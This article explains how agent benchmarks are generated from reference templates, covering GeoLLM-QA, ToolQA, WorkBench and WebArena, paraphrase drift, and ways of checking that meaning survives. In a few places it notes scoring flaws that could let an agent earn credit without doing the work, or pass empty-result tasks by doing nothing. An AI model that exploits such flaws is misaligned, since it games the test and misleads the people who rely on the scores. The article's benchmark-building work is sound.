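# Generating large agent benchmarks from reference templates: paraphrase, perturbation and human validation

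## What a template-generated agent benchmark is

A template-generated agent benchmark is a set of test tasks for AI agents, built from a few dozen questions that people have written or approved. A language model turns those questions into hundreds or thousands of variants and often writes the answers too.

An agent, in this context, is a language model that carries out a request by calling tools, such as a database query, a map function or a program that finds ships in a satellite image. The model does not run the tools itself. In the exchange described in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, an application sends the model a request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The application runs the corresponding code, returns the output to the model, and receives either a final answer or another call.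 For example, if a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model has a get_weather tool, it calls that tool with Paris as the location, receives a temperature, and uses it to write an answer. Longer jobs take many more calls. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 calls per task on a set of realistic desktop work.

A benchmark is a collection of such requests with a way of scoring what the agent does. Each item consists of the question, a reference answer, and whatever else the scorer needs. In a quiz for language models, the reference answer can be a single word. Agents are harder to score because what an agent writes can differ from what it has done. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent tells the user the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists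 in the database. The final state is the condition of the environment (database, map, files) when the agent stops. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way of scoring it. Somebody records one correct sequence of tool calls, and an agent passes if it reaches the state that sequence produces, by any route.

### Why hand-written tasks are slow to make

A single item of this kind needs plain-language instructions, a configured environment, a correct sequence of calls, and a check that the target state is consistent and that an agent can reach it. Keren and colleagues list these requirements to explain why benchmarks take so much work to build. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, built a benchmark in which an agent researches a topic on the web and turns the findings into a slide deck, document or spreadsheet. They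 estimate 9 to 18 hours of expert work per task. They reached 110 tasks partly by reworking existing ones. For example, they turned a presentation on the history of video games for 7th-graders into one on CRISPR gene editing for 10th-graders and kept many of the steps. This is template reuse done by hand, and each new task still needed its own scoring program.

For *OSWorld 2.0*, annotators learned unfamiliar software from tutorials, drafted a task, built its files and environment, and wrote its scoring code. A second annotator reviewed each draft. Two independent annotators then completed the finished task end to end, and several frontier agents attempted it so that gaps in the scoring would show. This process produced 108 tasks.

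Having a model build the tasks lowers the cost, though perhaps by less than one would expect. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 builds the tasks, an automatic checker sends them back for repair, and people review the quality at the end. Each of the benchmark's 40 accepted tasks still costs about $35 to $40 and takes one to two hours. *OSWorld 2.0* also tried model-written proposals but kept them only as a source of ideas. The proposals had unrealistic input files, combined unrelated operations, and missed alternative valid solutions, which could let an agent earn credit without doing the work.

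Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) faced much the same dilemma three years earlier when they built *ToolQA*. Experts write good questions, but slowly. A model working alone writes questions that nobody can answer, invents facts that are not in the data, or writes questions too easy to require a tool. They had people choose the kinds of question and automated the rest, and template-generated benchmarks are based on that compromise.

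Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. A more mature agent may need a larger and harder set, because the remaining differences are small. A few dozen templates already fall in that starting range. The case for generating a thousand items from them depends on whether the variants add information that the templates lack, which can't be determined from the item count.

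### GeoLLM-QA, from 25 templates to 1,000 tasks

Singh, Fore and Stamoulis (2024), in *Evaluating Tool-Augmented Agents in Remote Sensing Platforms*, built GeoLLM-QA at Microsoft to test agents that work with satellite imagery. In their motivating example, an analyst zooms in on a map, draws a region and types "Detect all objects here". The location of "here" depends on the position of the map, so they built a web application with a working map, 117 tools and about 5,000 images from three public datasets. The images come with dates, coordinates and labels for 80 object categories.

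They write each item as {q, T, r, S}:

- q is the user's question.
- T = {t₁, t₂, …} is the reference tool sequence. Each step tᵢ = {toolᵢ, argsᵢ} pairs a tool with its arguments. In spite of the set braces, the order matters.
- r is the textual reply to the user.
- S is the final state: where the map is, which database the application has loaded, which data are on display.

*GeoLLM-Engine* (Singh, Fore and Stamoulis, 2024), a paper from a sister project, gives the example of a request for all golf-course images in a land-use dataset between January 2015 and May 2016. T has four steps: load the database, filter by land-cover class, filter by date, and plot. S is an application with that dataset loaded and those images on the map, and r is the short message the agent should give the user. Keeping the four parts separate is useful because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. It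 may reach the right S after unnecessary steps in T, or write a convincing r when the map shows the wrong thing.

The benchmark simplifies detection throughout. When the agent chooses a detector and a set of images, the detector returns the dataset's own labels, so its results are perfect. Any ship missing from the output is therefore the agent's error rather than the detector's.

To build the benchmark, Singh and colleagues first collected 25 template questions that cover the range of remote-sensing work, such as finding objects or detecting change between images. They then had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, attempt each question while a person gave feedback by pressing buttons, and they gave the model its earlier successes and failures as examples. A reference template is a question together with a solution that a person has checked in this way.

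In the second step, GPT-4, the generator model, wrote variations of every template. Its prompt described the datasets, for example with a database schema listing all valid category names, so that it could pick combinations that exist in the data. The researchers set a ratio of nine "correct" questions to one "incorrect" question, which has the general form of a genuine question but is based on something false. The 1,000 tasks therefore include about 900 correct and 100 incorrect questions. Each template family, the group of items generated from one template, has an average of 40 items.

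Finally GPT-4 solved the questions with the platform's tools, helped by similar solved examples that the system retrieved from the templates, while people validated the overall correctness. A close relative, GPT-4 Turbo, was afterwards one of the two models under test. (It completed about 35% of the tasks at best, a figure from early 2024 that says nothing about current agents.)

Singh and colleagues print one reference question with two of its variants. The reference reads "Use the YOLO detector to detect fishing vessels in xview3 images around Ancona", followed by an instruction to plot the results. YOLO is an object-detection model and xview3 a set of radar images. Laid out by slot, the places in a template that take a value, the three questions compare as follows:

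| Label in the paper | Detector | Object | Dataset | Place | Show on map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | YOLO | fishing vessels | xview3 | Ancona | yes |
| Paraphrased | RetinaNet | yachts | xview1 | Barbados | yes |
| Perturbed | NoNet | Zeppelins | none named | the mythical city of Atlantis | no |

The label "paraphrased" is misleading here, because the Barbados question is a value substitution. A paraphrase changes the wording of a question but not its meaning, so the answer stays the same. The Barbados question has new values in all four slots, which means new arguments in the tool calls and a new result on the map. The template's checked solution can be reused for a true paraphrase, but a value substitution needs a new solution, which a person or a program has to get right.

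The Atlantis question is a perturbed question, which an agent cannot carry out as asked. It combines an invented detector, an imaginary place and an unlikely object. An agent might decline it because of any of these.

### Where the method comes from

Templates with slots are older than tool-using agents. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted behavioral testing from software engineering, where a tester checks a system's output for a given input without examining how the system works inside. Their tool, CheckList, lets a user write a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", list words for each slot, and generate every combination, such as "I didn't love the food". A commercial sentiment classifier of the time failed 76.4% of the cases in this negation test.

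CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test, like a unit test in software, uses simple inputs with known labels. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the city in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests derive from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs relate and so works even when nobody knows the correct output. Paraphrasing a question in an agent benchmark is an invariance test, and perturbing one resembles a directional test. Ribeiro and colleagues also used a language model, RoBERTa, to suggest words for the template slots, and the user picked the suitable ones.

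CheckList never needed a worked solution, because the label for a remark about food is positive, negative or neutral, and the person who writes the template knows which. An agent item requires a sequence of calls with the right arguments, and the later projects differ mostly in where they get that sequence.

Zhuang and colleagues used a program to compute the answers in ToolQA. People selected the question templates, one program filled them with values from databases and other reference material, and another ran the matching chain of operations over the same material to extract the answer. GeoLLM-QA reports adopting ToolQA's three-step process, but it uses GPT-4 and human validators where ToolQA used a program. This change matters because a correct program for a template gives the right answer for every value in the slots, whereas a model that solves each question separately can make a mistake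 on any of them.

Singh and colleagues identified the human effort of writing templates as a main bottleneck and built GeoLLM-Engine to try to get past it. Team members wrote 250 queries, and GPT-4 Turbo, running on 100 nodes in parallel, turned them into 100,000 prompts that span half a million tasks. An item entered the benchmark if nine of ten generated solutions ended in the same state. Singh and colleagues also report that adding more tasks of uniform complexity taught them little because agent performance barely varied, which weakens the case for building a benchmark this large.

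The next benchmark was smaller again. *Multi-Agent Geospatial Copilots for Remote Sensing Workflows* (Lee, Paramanayakam et al., 2025) tested GeoLLM-Squad, a system that divides remote-sensing work among specialized agents with 521 functions between them. GPT-4o drafted 56 sample prompts, and people vetted the solutions. GPT-4o then generated 250 more tasks with solutions for each agent, about 2,000 in all.

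In more recent work, Keren and colleagues sample plausible sequences of tools first, then have a language model write a task to fit each one. They object that an author who starts from a scenario never explores the space of possible tool combinations, so the benchmark covers only the ones the author happened to think of.

### How much people take part

Engineers and lawyers used terms for degrees of human control well before benchmark builders adopted them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons use force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons act under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons act without any human input. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* apply the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" to the oversight of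 AI systems in general.

The GeoLLM papers contain an example of each. People were in the loop for GeoLLM-QA's 25 templates, because a person's feedback steered GPT-4 to the solution of each one. They were on the loop for its 1,000 final answers: the model produced them, and people supervised and could correct the outcome without approving every step. GeoLLM-Engine had people out of the loop, as Singh and colleagues describe it. Once the team had validated the templates, it used agreement among the model's own solutions to determine what counted as correct.

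The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not firm. Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considered their supervision too limited, and it warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. A validator who skims hundreds of plausible tool sequences faces a similar risk, though a far less dangerous one. Singh and colleagues don't report how many GeoLLM-QA answers a person examined or how many needed correction, so "on the loop" could describe anything from a full review to a few spot checks.

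### Wrong items, duplicates and leakage

Limited supervision matters because some items will be wrong. A question may have no valid solution, or the stored solution may be mistaken, so an agent that acts correctly loses the point. Keren and colleagues note that reviewers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and that a corrected edition followed. When items are generated from templates, a flaw in one template can also appear in every item generated from it.

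Duplication is harder to spot because every item may be sound. Keren and colleagues measure coverage by the ordered list of tool names in the reference solution, ignoring the question's wording. The Ancona and Barbados questions both require loading images, filtering them by location, running a detector and plotting the result. By that measure they may well be the same test, and 1,000 items from 25 templates could contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct tests.

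Leakage, or contamination, occurs when benchmark items or close variants of them end up in a model's training data. To avoid this, Zhuang and colleagues chose reference material that they believed the models of 2023 had not seen. In a template-generated benchmark, close variants are the larger concern, because a model that has trained on a few items from one family has in effect practiced for the rest.

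## Writing and solving the reference templates

To make a reference template, a benchmark builder chooses something users need, writes a question with slots about it, limits each slot to values that occur in the data, and records a checked solution.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed instructions for writing templates. The benchmark tests agents on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. Its builders chose the kinds of site by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Annotators then explored the sites and wrote tasks under three rules. A task had to need more than one or two actions, such as posting a greeting on a forum rather than just clicking on the forum. It had to be creative, for example through an added constraint. Finally, the annotators had to turn it into a template and supply several values for each variable. A request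 for a Reddit account that matches the user's GitLab account became "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one".

The solution needs slots that match those in the question. *DBLP-QuAD* (2023), a set of questions about a database of computer-science publications, defines a template as a tuple t = (s, Q, E, P). Here s is a database query with placeholders, Q is a set of four to seven wordings of the question, E is the set of placeholders for entities such as authors, and P is the set of relations that the query uses. When a program puts an author's name into the question, it puts the same author's identifier into the query, and running the query gives the answer. In an agent benchmark, a sequence of tool calls replaces the query s.

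### A flight question from ToolQA

One of ToolQA's templates reads "Did the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} get canceled or diverted?" The answers come from a table of about four million flights from 2022 and 2023, which lists each flight's origin, destination and date and whether it was canceled or diverted. In one example, Zhuang and colleagues filled the slots with LAX and MDW (airports in Los Angeles and Chicago) and January 9, 2022. The solution is a program that loads the table, keeps the rows whose origin, destination and date match these values, and reads the canceled and diverted columns. The program repeats these steps for each new set of values.

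The template's phrase "the flight" assumes that the route had only one flight that day. If there were three and one was canceled, both "yes" and "no" are defensible. ToolQA's full list of templates doesn't include this question. The closest template on the list avoids the ambiguity with two extra slots, for the carrier and flight number.

The answer to the question is also usually "no", because most flights are neither canceled nor diverted. If a program picks rows at random, an agent that always answers "no" will do well. A builder who wants to keep the template has to pick canceled flights on purpose.

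Slot names also need checking. Eight of the ten easy flight templates in the printed list have {ORIGIN} where the date belongs, so a program that filled them in literally would produce "from LAX to MDW on LAX". A worked example elsewhere in the paper has a date in that position, so the error is probably only in the printed list. Some of the easy publication templates ask how many papers two people wrote together but use {AUTHOR} for both, so a simple find-and-replace would insert the same name twice. The hard templates avoid this by using {AUTHOR-1} and {AUTHOR-2}.

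### Three ways of getting templates

ToolQA showed ChatGPT samples of the reference data and asked it for template questions with answers. People then kept the templates that a language model could not answer from memory but could answer from the data. This left 55 easy templates, which mostly ask for a single fact, and 62 hard ones, which need a calculation or comparison over several facts. The benchmark has 1,530 questions, 800 easy and 730 hard, but 100 of the easy ones have no template because they are school math problems that ChatGPT had failed. The rest are spread unevenly across the templates, and one template about scientific results supplied 100 easy questions.

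The selection seems to have worked for the models of 2023. Without tools, ChatGPT answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones. The selection would need repeating for current models, which can answer more from memory. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoKTools, a template-based benchmark of questions about places. A model without tools scored 41 out of 100 on it, and Google's full agent scored 86. Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, but the 41 suggests that templates meant to measure tool use may produce questions a model can answer without tools.

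For GeoLLM-QA, Singh and colleagues divided the work the other way round, with people supplying the questions and GPT-4 finding the solutions with coaching. The model does the slower part of the job, and people can often check the result quickly because a map of the wrong region is obvious. An unnecessary tool call in the middle of a solution is harder to notice.

For GeoLLM-Engine, the same team collected intents, which are high-level requests like those a user would make. Staff wrote the intents following guidelines from WebArena, GPT-4 Turbo proposed a solution to each, and staff confirmed the correct solutions with feedback buttons. The team chose the number of queries to cover all of the platform's roughly 175 tools. Tasks took seven or eight tool interactions on average, so 250 queries were enough.

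Singh and colleagues then broke the confirmed solutions into individual calls, removed duplicates, and kept one template for each tool. A model could use the stored call for zooming to one place to write the call for Vienna. These templates are much smaller than those in GeoLLM-QA, and a generator can combine them into tasks that nobody wrote.

Templates that cover every tool can still miss most pairs of tools. About 175 tools form over 15,000 possible pairs, while 250 solutions of seven or eight calls contain only about 1,600 consecutive pairs. Many of the missing pairs would make no sense, but some would be ordinary work that no template covers. Keren and colleagues avoid such gaps by starting from tool sequences instead of questions.

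### Values that belong together

Without information about a database's contents, a generator model may write a request for "fishing boats" when the label is "fishing vessel", or for a category that no image has. The schemas in GeoLLM-QA's prompt help prevent this. For GeoLLM-Engine, Singh and colleagues went further. They compiled the coordinates, dates, categories and titles of all the images and documents into one table, drew 1,000 entries at random, and gave the model their values.

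This makes each value valid separately, but a question needs a valid combination. Filling slots independently from value sets V₁, …, Vₖ draws from the full product V₁ × … × Vₖ, and usually only a small part of those combinations occur in the data. For example, in GeoLLM-Engine, the xView3 images have labels for vessels, and another dataset has labels for land use. "xView3" and "golf course" are both valid values, but no images match a question that combines them.

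ToolQA's invented personal agenda shows roughly how often this would happen. It has 9,494 entries across 100 names and 365 possible dates. One template is "What events does {NAME} have on {DATE} in the agenda table?" At most 26% of the 36,500 possible pairs of name and date have an entry, so a program that drew the name and date separately would get an empty result about three times in four. If it also drew a start time and an end time, nearly every result would be empty.

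Other combinations are impossible whatever the data contains. Most of ToolQA's hard templates about coffee prices have a start date and an end date, and if the two are drawn independently, the end date comes before the start date about half the time. WebArena's account template could ask for a GitLab account identical to the user's GitLab account.

Empty results matter because an agent can pass by doing nothing. Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *WorkBench*, tested agents on office work such as email and scheduling. They paired each question template with an outcome template, a function that returns the correct changes to the databases. In 122 of the 690 tasks the correct change is none, for example when the user asks to cancel meetings on a day that has no meetings. Such tasks are a fair test of restraint, but they are easy to pass by accident. Mixtral-8x7B, a weak agent on this benchmark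 in 2024, got 77% of them right and only 2% of the tasks that needed an action. (The best agents have since outgrown the test. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, report that Claude Fable 5 completes 98% of a corrected edition.)

An impossible combination can also lower the better agent's score. One WorkBench task asked the agent to push back the user's first meeting by two hours. The meeting in the calendar would then have ended at 18:30, but the instructions forbade meetings that end after 18:00. An agent that correctly refused lost the point. Only one task had this fault, and it depended on the calendar, so reading the template alone would not have revealed it. Styles and Miller corrected it by limiting the delay.

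The simplest way to make sure a question has an answer is to take all its values from one record. If LAX, MDW and the date come from the same row of the flight table, at least one flight must match. But busy airports have more rows, so they will dominate the questions. Builders who control the environment can instead change the data to fit the question. For example, when *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on macOS, changes a note's title from "Meeting Notes" to "Project Summary", it also changes the setup and scoring scripts to match.

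Sometimes no valid combination exists. *SCOPER* (2026) has 35 base templates for household tasks in two simulators. Three had no suitable scene in one simulator, so *SCOPER* used them only in the other. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests phone agents with 100 templates that each specify the parameters, starting state and success condition without naming an app. It kept a pairing of task and app only if the app supported the goal, an automatic success check worked, the run worked from start to finish, and a person could complete the task with the actions available to the agent.

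Changes to a task can conflict in the same way as values. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) alters tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, so that the agent has to consult the user. One alteration might remove a red shirt from the order history while another adds shirts in several colors to make a request ambiguous. The paper's code detects such conflicts and rejects the combination.

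### How many templates and how many variants

The number of items per template varies more than a hundredfold. The table below also includes WebChoreArena and AppWorld. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used WebArena's method to write more tedious web tasks. AppWorld's counts come from *Position* (2026), a paper on evolving language models that used AppWorld in its experiments.

| Benchmark | Source | Templates | Items | Items per template |
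|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Zhou and colleagues | 241 | 812 | 3.4 |
| ToolQA, without the math problems | Zhuang and colleagues | 117 | 1,430 | 12 |
| GeoLLM-QA | Singh and colleagues | 25 | 1,000 | 40 |
| GeoLLM-Engine | Singh and colleagues | 250 queries | 100,000 | 400 |
| WorkBench | Styles and colleagues | 69 | 690 | 10 |
| AppWorld | *Position* | 250 scenarios | 750 | 3 |
| WebChoreArena | Miyai and colleagues | 117 | 532 | 4.5 |
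| GeoLLM-Squad | Lee and colleagues | 56 sample prompts | about 2,000 | about 36 |
| MacAgentBench | *MacAgentBench* | 169 seed tasks | 676 | 4 |
| SCOPER, without combined tasks | *SCOPER* | 35 | 670 | 19 |
| GeoKTools | Slonim and colleagues | 92 | 305 | 3.3 |

The counts are only roughly comparable because a "template" can be a sentence with slots, a complete task or a scenario. Still, the three highest ratios come from the GeoLLM projects, where a language model wrote the variants. The ratios are below five in WebArena and WebChoreArena, where people supplied the values.

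The ratio can be low even when variants are easy to produce. Experts wrote 112 templates for GeoKTools, of which 92 survived development, and each has a program that computes the answer for any valid set of values. Slonim and colleagues could therefore have generated thousands of queries, but they sampled 305. More queries would also have cost more to run, since they ran each of the 220 test queries three times in four configurations with two models, or 24 runs per query.

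### Ambiguity in a template reaches every variant

Filling a template with new values leaves any unclear wording in place. If the template allows two readings and the solution follows only one, an agent that takes the other can fail every task in the family.

WorkBench had several faults of this kind. Ten email tasks showed line breaks in the message as the characters "\n", but the stored answer contained real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text exactly failed. Another template always displayed "more than", even when the program had computed the answer for "less than". In 56 tasks that asked for a chart "since" some date, the stored answer ended on the last day with data. An agent that used the current day as the end date drew the same chart but failed, because the end date was part of the file name. Styles and Miller corrected all of these faults in 2026, two years after the benchmark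 came out.

Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored answer is that the website cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed. For their own benchmark, they told annotators to remove ambiguity and specify the form of the answer, and three annotators cross-checked the tasks for each website. They still found many ambiguities only after agents had attempted the tasks, and went through several rounds of running the agents, analysing errors and revising the tasks. The work took over 300 hours for 117 templates. Testing a few variants of each template before generating the full set would catch some of these problems when only the template sentence needs correcting.

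The GeoKTools templates put much of the clarification into the question. In one, the agent must find the county in Nebraska farthest from Carhenge, a local landmark, and that county's median age in 2019. The question specifies using the landmark's center point and includes two labeled blanks for the answer. The solution fetches the county boundaries and the landmark's coordinates, measures the distances, picks the farthest county (the first alphabetically if there is a tie), and looks up its median age. The answer is Richardson County, 47.7.

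The question still does not specify which point of the county to measure from, and for another state and landmark, measuring from the center or the nearest edge could give different counties as the answer. The question also omits the solution's rule for ties.

Precise wording also makes a question less like a real request, since few people would tell an assistant which point represents a landmark. Slonim and colleagues call the GeoKTools queries deliberately synthetic, and they built a second benchmark without templates, using practitioners' problems. Three experts independently wrote a solution to each problem, and for four problems their methods were incompatible. For a problem about water quality, two experts measured the water's cloudiness from satellite images, while the third accepted only measurements taken at the water intakes.

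## Paraphrasing and substituting values

A generator model can vary a reference template while keeping it answerable by rewording the question (a paraphrase) or putting new values in the slots (a value substitution). The choice determines how much of the template's checked solution still applies.

### What a variant inherits from its template

In GeoLLM-QA's notation, an item is {q, T, r, S}, where q is the question, T the tool sequence, r the reply and S the final state. A paraphrase changes only the question, giving {q′, T, r, S}. A value substitution gives {q′, T′, r′, S′}. T′ keeps at most the tools of T and their order. Its arguments are new, and the reply and final state have to be worked out again.

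*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) expresses the rule for paraphrases as a metamorphic relation, a kind of test that compares two related outputs. The relation is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ changes the task description and ψ specifies how the correct final state should change. For a paraphrase, ψ is usually the identity (no change), so the agent may take a different route, but its final state has to pass the same check.

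Value substitution is also limited to requests that the same function can handle. A request that needs a different function is a new task and needs its own template. In the IBM study *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) prompted a model to write new requests that would each need a new tool. They told it not to just change the values, such as by turning a request for a double room for three nights at one hotel into a request for a single room for two nights at another, because the same function handles both.

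The Ancona question from GeoLLM-QA shows the difference. Singh and colleagues do not print its tool calls, so this sequence is illustrative and the tool names are invented:

1. load_dataset("xview3")
2. filter_by_place("Ancona")
3. detect_objects("YOLO", "fishing vessel")
4. plot_detections()

The first three variants in the table are also invented. The last is the one that GeoLLM-QA labels "paraphrased".

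| Operation | Question | Calls that change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Show me on the map where YOLO detects fishing vessels in the xview3 images around Ancona." | none | same |
| Paraphrase | "Take the xview3 images around Ancona, run YOLO on them to find fishing vessels, and map what it finds." | none | same |
| Value substitution | The reference question with Bergen in place of Ancona | 2 | new |
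| Value substitution | RetinaNet, yachts, xview1 and Barbados in place of the four original values | 1, 2 and 3 | new |

If a builder trusted the label and copied the Ancona answer to the Barbados question, the benchmark would fail an agent that mapped yachts around Barbados. Singh and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4 solve each question separately.

Substituting a value can sometimes change even the sequence of tools. If the platform had a separate tool for each detector, switching to RetinaNet would change a tool's name as well as an argument. Substituting a place name shared by two towns might require an extra lookup.

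### Writing the generation prompt

A prompt for value substitution needs the template, a description of the data (in GeoLLM-QA, the database schemas), some solved examples and the rules for combining values. Paraphrasing doesn't require knowledge of the data, so its prompt can be much shorter, with the question and a list of the parts that must stay unchanged.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor told Llama 3.1-70B to preserve the meaning of each request, including numbers and names, and to return only the new wording. They included one worked example, about a triangle with sides of 5, 4 and 3 units. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave stricter instructions in *AgentRobustBench*. They told GPT-5-mini to keep technical terms and not to change locations, people's names, numbers, dates or other specific entities. The paraphrasing prompt in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*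 (2026), written for math problems, also forbids adding or removing constraints and units.

A model only has to return text when it paraphrases, but when it substitutes values, it helps if it also lists the value it chose for each slot. A program can then check those values against the database and put them into the tool calls without extracting them from a sentence.

With a bare instruction to reword, a model tends to swap a few synonyms. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, got more variety by defining four levels of rewording:

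- "Mild" swaps synonyms or changes the formality.
- "Medium" reorders the information.
- "Strong" rewrites the request as conversation.
- "Naturalistic" imitates hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typos.

The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also rose from 0.7 at the mild level to 0.9 at the strong and naturalistic levels. GPT-4o wrote five variants of each task, and a filter removed variants shorter than ten characters.

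Another method is to specify how each problem should be reworded. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used 32 transformations, such as making a question polite, switching between active and passive voice, or addressing it to a chef. Detectors first scan each problem for features such as numbers, names and units, and a transformation runs only where it applies. Because each transformation is known, researchers can trace a wrong answer to a particular kind of rewording, which they can't do with a general request for variety.

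A less capable generator is sometimes better. Zhou and colleagues used the older GPT-4o-mini to add typos because stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to make them.

### How a paraphrase drifts

A paraphrase drifts when it no longer asks for quite the same thing. The stored answer then belongs to a different question. For the Ancona question, this could happen in several ways:

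- **A dropped constraint.** Without "xview3", the agent could reasonably load another dataset.
- **A changed scope.** "In the port of Ancona" covers a smaller area than "around Ancona".
- **A vaguer term.** "Boats" includes yachts and ferries as well as fishing vessels.
- **A changed action.** "Tell me about the fishing vessels" asks for a written reply, so an agent might never touch the map.
- **A giveaway.** "Call detect_objects with YOLO" names the tool that the agent was supposed to choose.

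Some published paraphrases have these faults. Rabanser and colleagues print a flight request in which the customer has three checked bags. In one of the strong rewordings, the customer has "a few bags with me", three in total, and the word "checked" is gone. An agent could take some of them for carry-on bags and book accordingly. (The main results of the study use the naturalistic level.)

Their example of naturalistic rewording includes a variant that makes the question easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the variant asks for the population of Paris. The answer is the same, but the agent no longer has to work out the country and its capital. Comparing answers would not reveal this kind of change.

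Verbs need particular care. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) tested models on coding requests that differed in a single verb. Asking a model to "write" a function often triggered a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function could produce a text reply. Those are different requests, so the models were not necessarily wrong to treat them differently. But a generator that varies wording can easily swap one such verb for another, and someone reading quickly may not notice.

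### Checking that the meaning survived

The check that requires the least work is slot matching, in which a program confirms that every value in the original also appears in the paraphrase. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* describes a version for numbers, in which the model has to paraphrase again until the numbers in the two texts match. The same check on the Ancona question would catch a missing "xview3".

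Slot matching can wrongly reject or accept a paraphrase. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor give changing "5 years" to "five years" as an example of a safe paraphrase, but a strict comparison of digits would reject it. The check would also accept a change from "longer than 50 meters" to "up to 50 meters", because the number is the same.

An entailment test compares the meaning of the original request and its paraphrase. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A builder can describe the completed task for each version of the request and have a model check whether each description entails the other. Suppose the original's description is "The map shows fishing vessels from the xview3 images around Ancona" and the paraphrase's is "The map shows fishing vessels around Ancona". The first entails the second, but the second does not entail the first, so the paraphrase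 has lost a constraint. If only the paraphrase entails the original, the paraphrase has added a constraint.

Thakur and colleagues use a related test, in which a language model decides whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone. This validator should accept "half an hour" for "30 minutes" and reject "72 hours" for "8 days". Nobody compared its decisions with human judgments, and it may have wrongly accepted one of the paper's own examples. The original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another. In the part of the rewording that the paper prints, that difference is the quantity to find. The model under test responded that it had too little information. If the full rewording leaves out the measurements, that response was correct and the validator should have rejected the question.

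A builder can also quiz a model on the rewritten text. *When Less is More* (2026), a paper about compressing long documents, includes a prompt for writing quiz questions that check for specific names replaced by general categories, missing list items, and reversed roles. Each answer must be copied exactly from the original text, so a vague rewording will fail. For the Ancona question, "What kind of vessel?" would expose a change to "boats".

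The last method is to have an agent solve both versions from the same starting point and compare the final states. This tests what the benchmark will score, but the states can match by coincidence. If every vessel in the Ancona images happens to be a fishing vessel, dropping "fishing" leaves the map unchanged. The states may also differ only because the agent made a mistake on one version.

Some paraphrases that change the solver's result are valid but confuse agents, which is what the benchmark is supposed to detect. Deleting every paraphrase that changes the result would therefore make agents look less sensitive to wording than they are. A person should review these paraphrases before the builder deletes any.

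### How often paraphrases drift

The measured rates are low, but they come from small samples. One of the IBM researchers read 50 paraphrased requests and found no change of meaning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate another 50 on a five-point scale, and it gave all of them the top score.

If reviewers find no errors in 50 paraphrases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. In a benchmark with 1,000 paraphrases, that would be about 60 wrong items.

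The top scores are also slightly too high. One of the 50 pairs changes "What day is it today?" to "What is the date today?" The judge noted that both need the same tool call, but "Tuesday" answers only the original question. The paraphrase inherits T but not necessarily r, so whether it counts as drift depends on what the benchmark scores.

Other kinds of rewriting caused more problems in the same audit. When GPT-5-mini reworded the descriptions of tool parameters, 3 of 46 samples became ambiguous. In one of them, "standard deviation" became "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that followed the new description could supply the wrong number. In the typo samples, the prompt prohibited changes to proper nouns, but one request still contained a patient called "Jonh" and a "Dr. Smmith". Constraints in the prompt reduce drift but don't always prevent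 it, so the checks are still necessary.

### How far scores move

Researchers have measured the effect of rewording on agents in several ways, with very different results.

| Study | Tasks | What changed | Scoring | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | 200 single requests, 9 models | one paraphrase per request | arguments must match a list of accepted values | down 7 to 17.5 points |
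| Zhou and colleagues (AgentRobustBench) | 199 single requests, 21 models | typos, paraphrased requests and paraphrased tool descriptions | fixed rules for each source benchmark | down 1 to 5 points |
| Gupta | 20 tasks with several steps, 2 models | synonyms, new order, paraphrase, distractors and corrections | final state | down 6 to 9 points |
| Rabanser and colleagues, τ-bench | 26 customer-service tasks, 15 models | five casual rewordings per task | final state of a database | small for most frontier models |
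| Rabanser and colleagues, GAIA | 165 research questions, 15 models | five casual rewordings per task | near-exact match of the answer | marked drops for several models |

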